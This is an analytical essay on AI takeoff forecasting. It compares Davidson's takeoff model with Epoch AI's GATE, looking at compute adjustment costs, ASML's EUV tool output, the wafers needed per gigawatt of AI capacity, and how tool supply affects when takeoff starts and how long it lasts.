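The cost also applies equally to more chips and better chips. In the equation, doubling hardware efficiency (H) has exactly the same effect on the year's growth in compute as doubling the budget (I_Q). If the planner is buying at an x of 0.5 and chips start performing twice as many operations per dollar, the same budget buys only 36% more compute. The equation implies that the extra operations are hard to supply even when they come from a better design that existing fabs can print.

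The effect remains when progress is steady. Epoch's default is that hardware efficiency initially improves by 27.5% a year. If chipmakers sell the same number of chips at the same ordinary price each year, and each year's chips are better by that amount, the compute stock will eventually grow at 27.5% a year. That growth requires an x of 0.575 and gives a price multiple of 4.4, nearly double the 2.3 it would be without any improvement, even though the industry has added no fabs.

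This is partly justified, because better chips sometimes do require new machines, though a model with no variable for wafers can't show how often. But a cost meant to represent lithography and fab construction should depend mostly on the number of wafers. *GATE* would overstate the cost of growth in compute that came mostly from better designs. It might understate the cost if the growth came mostly from more wafers, because its parameters leave out the possibility that the machines aren't available yet.

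Davidson's model and *GATE* differ most clearly when growth in chip production and hardware efficiency are combined. Davidson guesses that chip production can grow by 22% a year after wake-up. If hardware efficiency also improves by 27.5% a year, the compute stock eventually grows by about half each year. Davidson's model adds no scarcity premium for this growth, while in *GATE*, with the default settings, the planner would pay about seven times the ordinary price.

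*GATE* also treats the extra cost as resources used up. The planner subtracts all of I_Q from world output, but only the part worth I_q becomes hardware. Overtime and rushed construction do use up resources. In a real shortage, though, much of the higher price would become profit for firms such as Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, which their shareholders could spend or the firms could invest in more capacity. *GATE* acknowledges that its model has no market prices, so the model can't represent how high chip prices would give toolmakers the money and the incentive to expand.

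These simplifications avoid making an already difficult model harder to solve, and a single smooth cost lets the planner weigh faster AI progress against consumption and other investment. Epoch at least includes an effect of heavy demand on chip prices, which Davidson left unanalysed, and anyone who disagrees with the size of that effect can adjust it by changing two numbers.

### Where the two parameters come from

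The two-year timescale is based on VerWey's average fab construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years. Epoch concludes that under normal conditions the industry can expand fab capacity substantially in just under two years.

Like the construction times that Davidson used, these figures don't measure how many fabs the industry can build at once or how quickly toolmakers can expand. Between 1990 and 2020, the period VerWey studied, fabs could open on time with toolmakers supplying machines at their normal pace. If every chipmaker tried to expand at once, buildings might be finished before their lithography machines were ready. *GATE* mentions lithography, packaging and specialised chemicals as reasons the supply chain is hard to scale, but gives no measured growth rate for any of them.

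Converting construction time into a timescale causes another problem. Epoch AI explains that one divided by the timescale is the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. For a timescale of two years, that rate is 50% a year. But with the default exponent, the price multiple at that rate (x = 0.5) is already 3.75, and one more unit costs eight times the ordinary price. The explanation would be more reasonable with a quadratic cost, which gives a multiple of 1.5 at the same rate. Epoch raised the exponent to 4 but kept the explanation, so the adjustment cost is much higher than the explanation implies.

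Epoch chose the exponent by judgement, without using data on chip prices or chip production. *GATE* uses a quadratic cost for ordinary capital and argues that compute must be harder to expand, since its supply chain depends on advanced technology and materials. Epoch therefore assumed a "substantially steeper" cost for compute and chose an exponent of 4. A steeper cost is plausible, but the same argument would support 3 or 5 equally well, and both are within Epoch's range.

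Estimates of adjustment costs vary widely even for ordinary capital, which economists have studied for decades. *GATE* cites one study of the British economy that estimates a timescale of one to three years, and another whose estimates range from roughly 0.1 to 10 depending on the data and the formula. For AI hardware, Epoch has to set both a timescale and an exponent without comparable estimates of either. The paper's limitations section lists the adjustment cost of compute among the inputs that remain highly uncertain.

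The depreciation rate has a more direct but narrow source, the 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a failure rate of roughly 0.36 a year. Epoch uses 0.3 and mentions that replacement processors installed in 2017 lasted longer. Because the adjustment cost applies to replacements too, the depreciation rate also sets the lowest price multiple at which the stock of chips can stay constant. If only 20% of hardware wore out each year, that multiple would be 1.8 rather than 2.3.

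Epoch's example of the adjustment cost appears to contain a mistake. In both the paper and the documentation, Epoch describes a case with a quadratic cost and a timescale of one year, in which the planner invests 100% of the current stock per year, and states that adjustment costs consume around 70% of the investment. If x is the hardware added as a fraction of the current stock, spending equal to the stock's ordinary value means that ((x + 1)² − 1)/2 = 1, so x is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The planner therefore gets hardware worth about 73% of the money spent and loses about 27% to adjustment costs.

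Most likely, someone confused the share lost with the share kept. The figure is still wrong if "investing 100%" means adding hardware equal to the whole stock, because the loss is then 33%. With GATE's defaults for compute (an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years), spending the stock's ordinary value loses 63%, which is close to 70%, but the example specifies a quadratic cost. The mistake is in the description and doesn't show that the simulation is wrong. It could still mislead users who rely on the example to choose a timescale, since a quadratic cost is much milder than the text suggests.

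An outside reviewer who admired the model told Epoch that its formulas needed more justification, because many readers would not know why macroeconomists use them, perhaps especially the assumption about capital adjustment costs. The reviewer also called some of the assumptions about these costs controversial, but accepted that modellers have to start somewhere and that an explicit formula gives people something to argue about.

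In Benzell and Fradkin (2025), *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about *GATE*, the economist Andrey Fradkin complained that the model's account of how investment becomes effective compute relied on too many assumed formulas. He would rather have let the planner invest directly in effective compute, with a single number for how strongly compute responds to spending.

The reviewer's request that Epoch justify the adjustment cost seems more useful than Fradkin's shortcut of using a single response number. The shortcut would be simpler, but it would show even less of the supply chain. To justify the cost, Epoch would have to explain why it depends on chips in service rather than on factory capacity, and why better chips should incur it too.

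### Results that Epoch doesn't believe

According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner in GATE's default settings invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch's launch announcement three months earlier gave the share as 20%. The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They consider several reasons why actual investment is so much lower than the planner's, including expected regulation and the difficulty of capturing AI's benefits, but can't identify the main one. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, useful mainly for their general pattern, and warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan.

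Fradkin and Seth Benzell, the other economist on the podcast, put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome the obstacles to expanding production so quickly, and gave housing and clinical trials as examples. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings the interactive version allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. This is a reason for caution about the whole model, since its permitted settings seem to exclude futures in which AI has only a modest effect during the next few years.

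Epoch built three optional additions to GATE that make its results less extreme. One reduces the returns to research, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors uncertain about how much work AI will ever be able to automate. The third prevents workers whose tasks AI takes over from moving to other tasks. With all three, the economy still grows at 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

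The first addition alone barely changes investment in 2025. Together with investor uncertainty, it reduces the planner's initial investment from 24% of world output to around 15%. Because the adjustment cost is steep, this cut has a much smaller effect on how much hardware is bought. If hardware spending fell in the same proportion and the stock started at 10^28, first-year compute purchases would drop by only about 12%.

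The three additions change how much the planner chooses to invest, what research achieves and where people work. None of them introduces a construction delay or a limit on fabs and tools. A user can make the compute adjustment cost steeper, but can't make the planner wait for machines to be built.

According to its documentation, Epoch thinks the results depend most on the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research, rather than on the adjustment cost. Epoch bases this on its experience using the model, and had not yet published its planned sensitivity analysis. The judgment also applies only to changes in the cost's size. Replacing the cost with a delay could matter more, because the planner could not then buy a several-fold increase in compute during the first year at any price.

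## Do the models' numbers fit the growth of tool output?

AI computing capacity has been growing much faster than the stock of machines that print the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data on AI hardware, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The number of EUV tools in fabs grows by roughly a quarter a year. Chipmakers made up the difference by moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI and by getting more computation from each wafer.

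Neither takeoff model matches this record well. Under GATE's default settings, growth this fast should have raised hardware prices at least ninefold, but they rose nowhere near that much. Davidson's 22% growth rate is far below the recent growth of AI chip spending, though it is close to the growth ASML plans for its tools.

### How many EUV machines ASML makes

In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. These figures exclude the newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns. Sales are in line with the 2026 figure. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, an annual rate of 68, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

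Chip production depends more on the number of machines already in fabs than on one year's shipments. The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated in March 2026 that fabs had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Since EUV entered mass production only around 2020, this implies average shipments of about 45 a year up to 2025. The table starts from 275 machines and assumes that none of them retire.

| Year | EUV machines ASML can make | Growth in yearly output | Installed at year end | Growth in installed machines |
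| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 65 | | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 30% | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 30% | 535 | 26% |

Patel was more pessimistic. He expected ASML to make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion of its suppliers. On that forecast, output would grow by only about 9% a year, but the installed base would grow by about 20% a year, reaching 700 machines in 2030. Four months later, ASML was considering raising output to his 2030 level by 2028. If it does, and output then stays at 110 machines a year, the installed base will be about 755 in 2030.

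ASML has both overestimated and underestimated its growth. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes an older plan for capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, well above ASML's capacity in 2026. ASML may have postponed the expansion because orders were weak, so the shortfall doesn't prove it was unable to build the machines. In late 2025, ASML expected its 2026 sales to be at least as high as in 2025 and projected €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. Some of this increase comes from higher machine prices and from upgrades, so the number of machines has grown less than revenue.

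By October 2026, ASML no longer expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity by more than the extra 30%. This is good evidence that tools are becoming scarce. If suppliers such as Zeiss can keep up, it is also good evidence that Patel's figure of about 100 machines for 2030 was too low.

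### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

Patel converts EUV machines into AI capacity at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He starts with a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. Filling that gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process, 6,000 made with the older 5 nm process, and 170,000 wafers of memory.

A 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies about five passes for each of them. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Making 2 million passes in a year would therefore take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

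Those machines can print the chips for another gigawatt every year. If all 700 machines in Patel's 2030 forecast made AI chips, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by then, or about a quarter of that.

The ratio is sensitive to several of its inputs:

| Change to Patel's inputs | Machines per gigawatt |
| --- | --- |
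| None | 3.4 |
| Each machine exposes 150 wafers an hour | 1.7 |
| A 3 nm wafer needs 15 EUV passes | 2.9 |
| Each gigawatt needs twice as much memory | 4.7 |

All of these changes are plausible. Patel says he ignored improvements in wafers per hour to keep the discussion simple, although ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and strong demand for them helped its third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrading machines exceed guidance by about €400 million. Some versions of the 3 nm process need far fewer EUV layers than the first one did. On the other hand, new AI chips carry more and more memory.

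Takeoff models measure compute in operations, so a gigawatt is also an awkward unit for them. If the next chip does twice as many operations per watt and needs the same number of wafers per gigawatt, Patel's ratio doesn't change, even though each EUV machine supports twice as much compute.

### How compute outran the machines

Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. The 2.6-fold figure for the latest year suggests that the stock's growth has slowed towards the growth rate of additions, as expected if additions keep growing at a steady rate.

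In the first section's formula, new compute is the product of four factors. For 2025, we can estimate three of them and calculate the fourth.

| Factor | Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed EUV machines | ×1.2 | About 45 added to about 230 |
| Wafers per machine | ×1.05 | A guess |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | ×1.2 | From about 10% to 12% |
| Operations per wafer | ×1.65 | The remainder |
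| New AI compute per year | ×2.5 | Epoch's estimate |

The guess about wafers per machine is loosely based on Patel's remark that EUV machines' capabilities have more than doubled since the early models. If throughput alone doubled between 2020 and 2028, each year's new machines would be about 9% faster than the last year's, but the average machine in service would improve more slowly unless chipmakers bought many upgrades.

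Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, when supply was 3.2 to 3.5 million. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% across 2024 and 2025, so AI's share in 2024 was probably between 10% and 11%.

I would treat the remainder of 1.65 as only a rough measure of how much chips improved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes the method, which counts a wafer when a chipmaker uses it, even if the chip is still unfinished or in storage, so wafers from late 2024 could become part of the compute sold in 2025. Errors in the shares would also change the remainder, which falls to 1.3 if AI's share in 2024 was really 8%.

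Epoch's data on Nvidia's sales give more direct evidence for an earlier year. Nvidia sold about 400,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.07 million a year later, and their combined computing power rose 2.4-fold. Better chips contributed nothing to that growth, since the average chip became about 9% weaker, partly because many of the later chips were H20s, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. Sales of chips made with TSMC's 5 nm-class process rose 3.4-fold, far more than new EUV machines could account for, so Nvidia must have taken most of the extra wafers from other products or from spare capacity.

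By contrast, the total computing power of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, grew mainly because each chip became more powerful. According to Epoch's data, Google received about 560,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of 180,000 H100s. Two years later, Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them, shipped about 800,000, with the power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose 1.4-fold and their total computing power elevenfold, so computing power per chip rose nearly eightfold. Some of that gain came from larger chips, which use more of each wafer, so operations per wafer grew by less.

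The same caution applies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. Patel puts their speed at up to about 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice the H100 figure that *GATE* uses. But a Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon and the H100 has only one, so by this measure almost the whole gain came from using more silicon. Blackwell does much better on real workloads because it has faster connections and memory, which a count of operations leaves out.

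During this period, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, limited the supply of AI chips more than lithography did. The four big designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024, from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month to 35,000–40,000, and about 1.9-fold in 2025, to 65,000–75,000. These rates are much closer to the growth of AI compute than to the growth of EUV machines. TSMC could expand packaging quickly because it is a simpler process than printing chips, and AI buyers could get the chip wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers.

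### When will AI run out of other products' wafers?

A share of 12% leaves room for an eightfold increase, but AI's share of the newest process is already rising quickly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need, which Epoch's 12% leaves out. They also cover only the 3 nm process, while Epoch's estimate includes 5 nm wafers, most of which go to other uses.

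We can roughly convert this to a share of all advanced wafers. TrendForce (2026) cites a report that 3 nm capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. If capacity averages 160,000 a month, AI would use about 1.1 million 3 nm wafers in 2026. That would be about 27% of all 3 to 5 nm wafers if their total supply grew by a quarter from 2025. This share excludes Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still makes on a 5 nm-class process, so 30% is a cautious figure for AI's whole share in 2026.

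Patel's ratio gives a similar answer. If all 1.1 million wafers went into Rubin systems, they would provide about 20 gigawatts of new capacity and take up 70 EUV machines, a fifth to a quarter of those installed.

How long the remaining wafers last depends mainly on how quickly chips improve. The next table assumes that new AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that the supply of advanced wafers grows by 31% a year, with 25% more EUV machines and 5% more wafers per machine each year. It caps AI's share of those wafers at 80%, because people will presumably still want some phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

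| Yearly growth in operations per wafer | Required yearly growth in AI's share | Year AI reaches 80%, from 12% in 2025 | Year AI reaches 80%, from 30% in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 30% | 47% | 2030 | 2029 |
| 60% | 19% | 2036 | 2032 |

The 30% row seems the most reasonable to me because it is close to GATE's default of 27.5% for improvements in hardware per dollar. In that row, the two starting points give 2029 or 2030. After that, with the same improvements in chips and machines, new AI compute could grow by only about 70% a year. Much faster growth would require more tools, more productive tools or better chips.

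Shortages could start earlier than this. TSMC is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, and Chiam and colleagues expect that shortage to keep TSMC from meeting demand for the next two years. New EUV machines can't help until TSMC has somewhere to install them. In the meantime, phone makers can release some wafers. If a quarter of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. By Patel's ratio, those wafers are enough for about two gigawatts.

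Memory supply has less slack. AI chips already use nearly all HBM, so memory makers can supply more only by building new lines or converting lines that make ordinary memory. A converted line produces much less storage, because HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, and will soon need nearly four times as many.

Older fabs might also supply AI chips. Patel's interviewer suggested making them on 7 nm wafers, which need less advanced lithography. Patel thinks this could happen if buyers become desperate enough, but he expects the chips' performance to fall well short of their raw operation counts, because splitting a model across more, weaker chips means moving more data between them.

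### GATE's price multiple is far too high for recent years

If the compute stock grows 2.6-fold in a year and 30% of it wears out, buyers must add hardware equal to 1.9 times the opening stock. At GATE's default settings, that gives a price multiple of 35 with the model's usual one-year steps, or 15 if growth is continuous. AI chips bought since 2022 may be wearing out more slowly than the default rate, but even with no depreciation the multiple is between 9 and 24.

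The implied spending is just as implausible. The chips in Epoch's sales data from 2022 to September 2024 have the combined computing power of about 5 million H100s, which would cost $150 billion at $30,000 each. To expand that stock 2.6-fold in a year, the planner in *GATE* would have to spend about $10 trillion, or $4.7 trillion with continuous growth. Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as only now approaching $1 trillion a year. That spending also covers buildings and power, and the stock to expand is now much larger.

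Scarcity has raised some prices. Chiam and colleagues report that rents are rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, which are almost two generations old. Patel says memory makers have raised prices a lot, and he expects their prices to double or triple again. Memory accounted for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, so tripling its price would multiply the total component cost by about 2.3. According to Patel, TSMC was not raising prices in March, and ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their capability improved.

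The sources of growth help explain the low premium. Better designs, diverted wafers and new packaging lines all add compute without requiring many more EUV machines, but *GATE* applies the same adjustment cost to every source of growth. Epoch's own parameter ranges include values that fit much better. The mildest, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, give a price multiple of 4.1 for 2.6-fold growth, or 2.8 if growth is continuous.

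The steeper default may still be about right once AI has absorbed most of the wafers used for other chips. At 70% growth a year, the default multiple is about 10. Buyers haven't yet had to rely on growth that comes mainly from new fabs, so the recent record doesn't show whether they would have to pay that much for it.

I doubt that the price of tools would be the main obstacle, though. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at about $50 billion, and the cost of the 3.5 EUV machines needed for it at about $1.2 billion. ASML's third-quarter sales suggest slightly less, about $270 million per machine. If ASML charged ten times as much, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by at most 22%, and by much less if the increase were spread over several years of chip production. AI companies could afford that, but they would find it harder to get a machine by next year. Even after building one,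 ASML has to take it apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it, which takes many months.

### Davidson's 22% fits the tools better than the spending

Spending on AI chips has grown much faster than Davidson's 22%, which is equivalent to 25% over a year. The four big designers spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, an increase of 136%. At the prices Epoch assumes for each type of chip, Nvidia's AI chip sales rose from $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Davidson projected that spending on discrete graphics processors would take until 2030 to grow fivefold. His category includes chips for video games, so it grows more slowly, but that can't explain the gap between his projection and an eightfold rise in AI chip sales in two years.

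Whether his "wake-up" has happened makes little difference here, because his rates before and after it are almost the same. Spending is unlikely to keep more than doubling every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

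The comparison looks much better if we read Davidson's figure as the growth rate of production capacity, as he seems to have meant it. ASML's plans imply that the number of installed EUV machines will grow by 24% to 26% a year through 2028, almost exactly his 25%. Yearly output of new machines would grow a little faster, at 30%. The agreement is partly luck, since he used no data on tool shipments, and it applies only to the most advanced chips. The older SemiAnalysis article reports a forecast that the world's total wafer capacity would grow by just 6.5% a year during the 2020s.

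His model's larger error is in how fast AI compute grows while chipmakers can still move wafers from other products to AI. With 22% growth in chips and his initial 25% improvement in FLOP per dollar, the compute stock eventually grows about 1.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch observed. Over three years, the length of his median takeoff, the stock would grow 4-fold at the first rate and almost 18-fold at the second. A takeoff that began in 2026 could therefore have much more hardware than his model allows. For one that began in the 2030s, his assumption about chip production would be close to what ASML's current plans could support.

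## What changes if tool supply grows slowly or quickly?

Suppose developers have to scale up their largest training run by four orders of magnitude (OOMs) during takeoff, as in Davidson's central case. Together, better software, better chips and the run's growing share of the world's chips add 0.6 OOMs a year. If the number of installed chip-making tools grows 10% a year, and chip production grows with it, takeoff lasts 6.2 years. If the number of tools doubles every year, takeoff lasts 4.4 years.

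All of these growth rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out any feedback from AI helping with research or enlarging the economy. But it shows why tool supply has a fairly modest effect here. Tool supply adds 0.04 orders of magnitude a year if it grows by 10% annually and 0.30 if it doubles annually, while everything else adds 0.6.

Tool supply also affects when takeoff starts. Under Davidson's central guesses, takeoff starts when the largest training run is 7.5 OOMs larger than the largest publicly known run in mid-2022. The table applies the same invented rates to that 7.5-OOM gap.

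| Yearly growth in installed tools | Years from mid-2022 to the start of takeoff | Length of takeoff in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Raising growth in tool supply from 10% to 100% makes takeoff start 3.4 years earlier and shortens it by 1.8 years. Feedback would probably make the effect on the start even larger relative to the effect on takeoff length, because AI speeds up research mostly during takeoff, when tools have less time to make a difference.

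If full automation still needs 10^36 FLOP but the gap is only two orders of magnitude, and tools grow at 25% a year, takeoff starts about three years later and lasts about three years less, so full automation arrives on the same date. Slower tool growth, by contrast, delays the start, lengthens takeoff and postpones full automation.

### What ASML would have to ship

The rates in the table describe growth in the number of machines installed in fabs, which changes more slowly than the toolmakers' output. On the previous section's estimate, chipmakers will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026. ASML would have to ship another 340 to double that number in 2027, about five times its 2026 capacity, but only 34 to raise it by 10%, about half of that capacity. Neither is likely in 2027.

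The next table compares three paths for ASML's output. In the middle one, ASML carries out the 30% expansions it has planned or is studying for 2027 and 2028, and then continues at that pace. No machines are retired.

| Year end | Output stays at 65 a year | Output grows 30% a year | Output doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| 2027 | 405 | 425 | 470 |
| 2028 | 470 | 535 | 730 |
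| 2029 | 535 | 678 | 1,250 |
| 2030 | 600 | 864 | 2,290 |

If ASML stopped expanding, fabs would have only 12% fewer machines at the end of 2028 than on the middle path. By the end of 2030, fabs have almost four times as many machines on the fastest path as on the slowest, a difference of about 0.6 OOMs. In the opening example, software, better chips and reallocation add that much in a single year. The gap widens quickly after 2030, because the number of machines nearly doubles every year on the fastest path and grows by only about 10% a year on the slowest.

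### Reallocation postpones the problem

In Davidson's central case, developers raise the largest run's share of the world's compute tenfold in about three years. While this lasts, slow growth in chip production makes little difference. We can see this by splitting up his eight-year takeoff from human investment alone. (The calculations here keep the average contributions of software and better chips the same, and assume that the compute stock grows at the same rate as production.)

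With chip production growing at his 22% rate, developers take 2.9 years to cross the first two orders of magnitude and 5.3 years to cross the other two. If chip production stopped growing, these would take 3.7 and 7.3 years. Stopping growth therefore adds about nine months to the first half of the gap and two years to the second.

Developers can also move compute from other uses to training. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this could let leading companies keep their training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if growth in their total compute slowed.

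Chipmakers can move wafers from phones and PCs to AI. The previous section's middle estimate was that these wafers would run out around 2029 or 2030. A takeoff that starts before then might be mostly over by the time slow tool growth has much effect. If it starts later, tool supply could affect it from the first year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also argues that if developers scale up training runs before AI becomes very capable, they use up the room for a sudden jump in training compute during takeoff. Davidson doesn't conclude that they should, since larger runs today might alert investors and governments sooner and bring powerful AI forward by many years. If developers have already used up that room, his growth rates give a takeoff of 10.9 years instead of about eight. Raising the growth rate of chip production from 10% to 40% then shortens takeoff by 3.7 years, compared with 2.8 years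 when the share of compute used for training can still rise tenfold.

### Chip supply compared with Davidson's other inputs

The next table varies one part of Davidson's human-investment calculation at a time. The ranges come from his report, except for the lower end of the training share, which is the case just described, with no room left. These are hand calculations, not runs of his simulation. The central case lasts about eight years.

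| Input | Range | Length of takeoff in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gap | 1 to 8 OOMs | 1.4 to 19 |
| Compute needed for full automation | 10^30 to 10^38 FLOP | 4.1 to 12.2 |
| Room to raise the largest run's share | 2 to 0 OOMs | 5.8 to 10.9 |
| Growth in chip production | 40% to 10% | 6.7 to 9.5 |
| Delay before better chips reach buyers | 0 to 2.5 years | Changes by less than a year |
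| Ceiling on chip spending | Around 10% of world output | Usually no change |

The size of the gap matters most by far. The estimate of 19 years for a gap of eight orders of magnitude is probably too long, because research spending would make chips improve faster in the later years, but correcting this wouldn't change the ranking.

The training requirement affects the length of takeoff only because Davidson links it to the gap. If the gap were fixed, a higher requirement would only delay the start. He expects a gap of two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needs just 10^30 FLOP, because AI in 2022 was already fairly close to that amount but could do few tasks. If full automation needs 10^38 FLOP or more, he expects a gap of five or six.

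In his random simulations, the chance of a slow takeoff rises from 49% to 74% when the median requirement rises from about 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP. Slow takeoff here has a common definition, that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

The delay before better chips reach buyers ranks low because a steady delay hardly changes a growth rate. If chips improve by 25% a year but reach buyers a year late, buyers always have worse chips than they would without the delay, but their chips still improve by 25% a year. The delay lengthens takeoff only if progress speeds up along the way.

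A longer delay could therefore matter much more once AI does chip research. Davidson thinks FLOP per dollar may double in months by the time AI can do every cognitive task. If it doubled every six months, lengthening the delay from one year to 2.5 years would put buyers' chips three more doublings behind, a factor of eight. This could happen even if AI gave toolmakers no help.

The spending ceiling rarely matters in Davidson's simulations, but spending may be closer to it now. AI capital spending is already a little under 1% of world output. At Davidson's growth rate, that share would take about twelve years to reach 10%. If it kept growing as fast as spending on AI chip components did in 2025, it would take about three.

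Davidson also published results for five scenarios from the full simulation. Three have short, medium and long timelines, apparently because they assume different training requirements, and the other two are aggressive and conservative versions of the medium one.

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation, in years | Takeoff without it, in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short timelines | 3.7 | 16.5 |
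| Medium timelines | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

(The 14.0 in the second row is longer than the twelve years in his summary, so it may come from a different version of the model.) The difference between the aggressive and conservative scenarios is almost ten times the difference that chip production makes in the hand calculation. Automation shortens takeoff by 0.5 to 48 years, depending on the scenario. A better estimate of the gap, or of how much AI speeds up research, would improve predictions of takeoff length more than a better forecast of tool supply would.

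### GATE's mildest and steepest settings

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a steeper adjustment cost corresponds to slow tool growth. None of the model variations Epoch has described changes this cost, so the effect of its two parameters has to be inferred from the equation.

If the planner buys as much hardware in one year as the whole existing stock (x = 1), the price multiple is 10 at the default settings. At the mildest setting in Epoch's range (χ = 3, a = 1), the multiple is (2³ − 1)/3, or about 2.3. At the steepest (χ = 5, a = 4), it is (5⁵ − 1)/20, or about 156.

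The timescale affects the multiple more than the exponent does. Raising the timescale from one year to four, with the exponent at its default of 4, increases the multiple from 3.8 to 39. Raising the exponent from 3 to 5, with the timescale at its default of two years, increases the multiple from 4.3 to 24.

The next table shows how many times larger the compute stock becomes in a year if the planner starts with the default hardware budget of $200 billion.

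| Setting | Stock of 10^28, one-year step | Stock of 10^28, continuous growth | Stock of 10^29, one-year step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest (χ = 3, a = 1) | 3.6 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Default (χ = 4, a = 2) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Steepest (χ = 5, a = 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.98 |

The continuous column overstates the range because it assumes that spending rises in proportion to the stock during the year. Growing 14-fold would therefore take a budget 14 times larger by December. The first column is closer to what a fixed $200 billion buys. With the more realistic starting stock of 10^29 FLOP a year, the range is narrower still, and at the steepest setting the stock shrinks because the planner can't quite replace the hardware that wears out.

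In Davidson's model, a steeper cost also affects the timing of takeoff differently from slower growth. Suppose the planner's budget grows 2.6-fold every year and chips don't improve. The compute stock eventually grows 2.6-fold a year too, whatever the values of χ and a, but the same budget supports a smaller stock when the cost is steeper. The stock is about five times smaller at the default setting than at the mildest one, and about 21 times smaller at the steepest setting than at the default.

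At this growth rate, the default setting delays any amount of compute by about 1.8 years compared with the mildest setting, and the steepest setting adds another 3.2 years. So if budgets follow a fixed path, a steeper cost in *GATE* mostly delays the start of takeoff and has little effect on its length. In Davidson's model, by contrast, slower growth in chip production widens the shortfall every year, so it also lengthens takeoff.

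The planner would adjust to a steeper cost. It might start buying earlier, or decide that some of the hardware isn't worth the price. Meanwhile, AI would add less to world output, leaving less to invest. These effects could lengthen takeoff, but only running the full model would show by how much.

### Forecasts that start from a compute path

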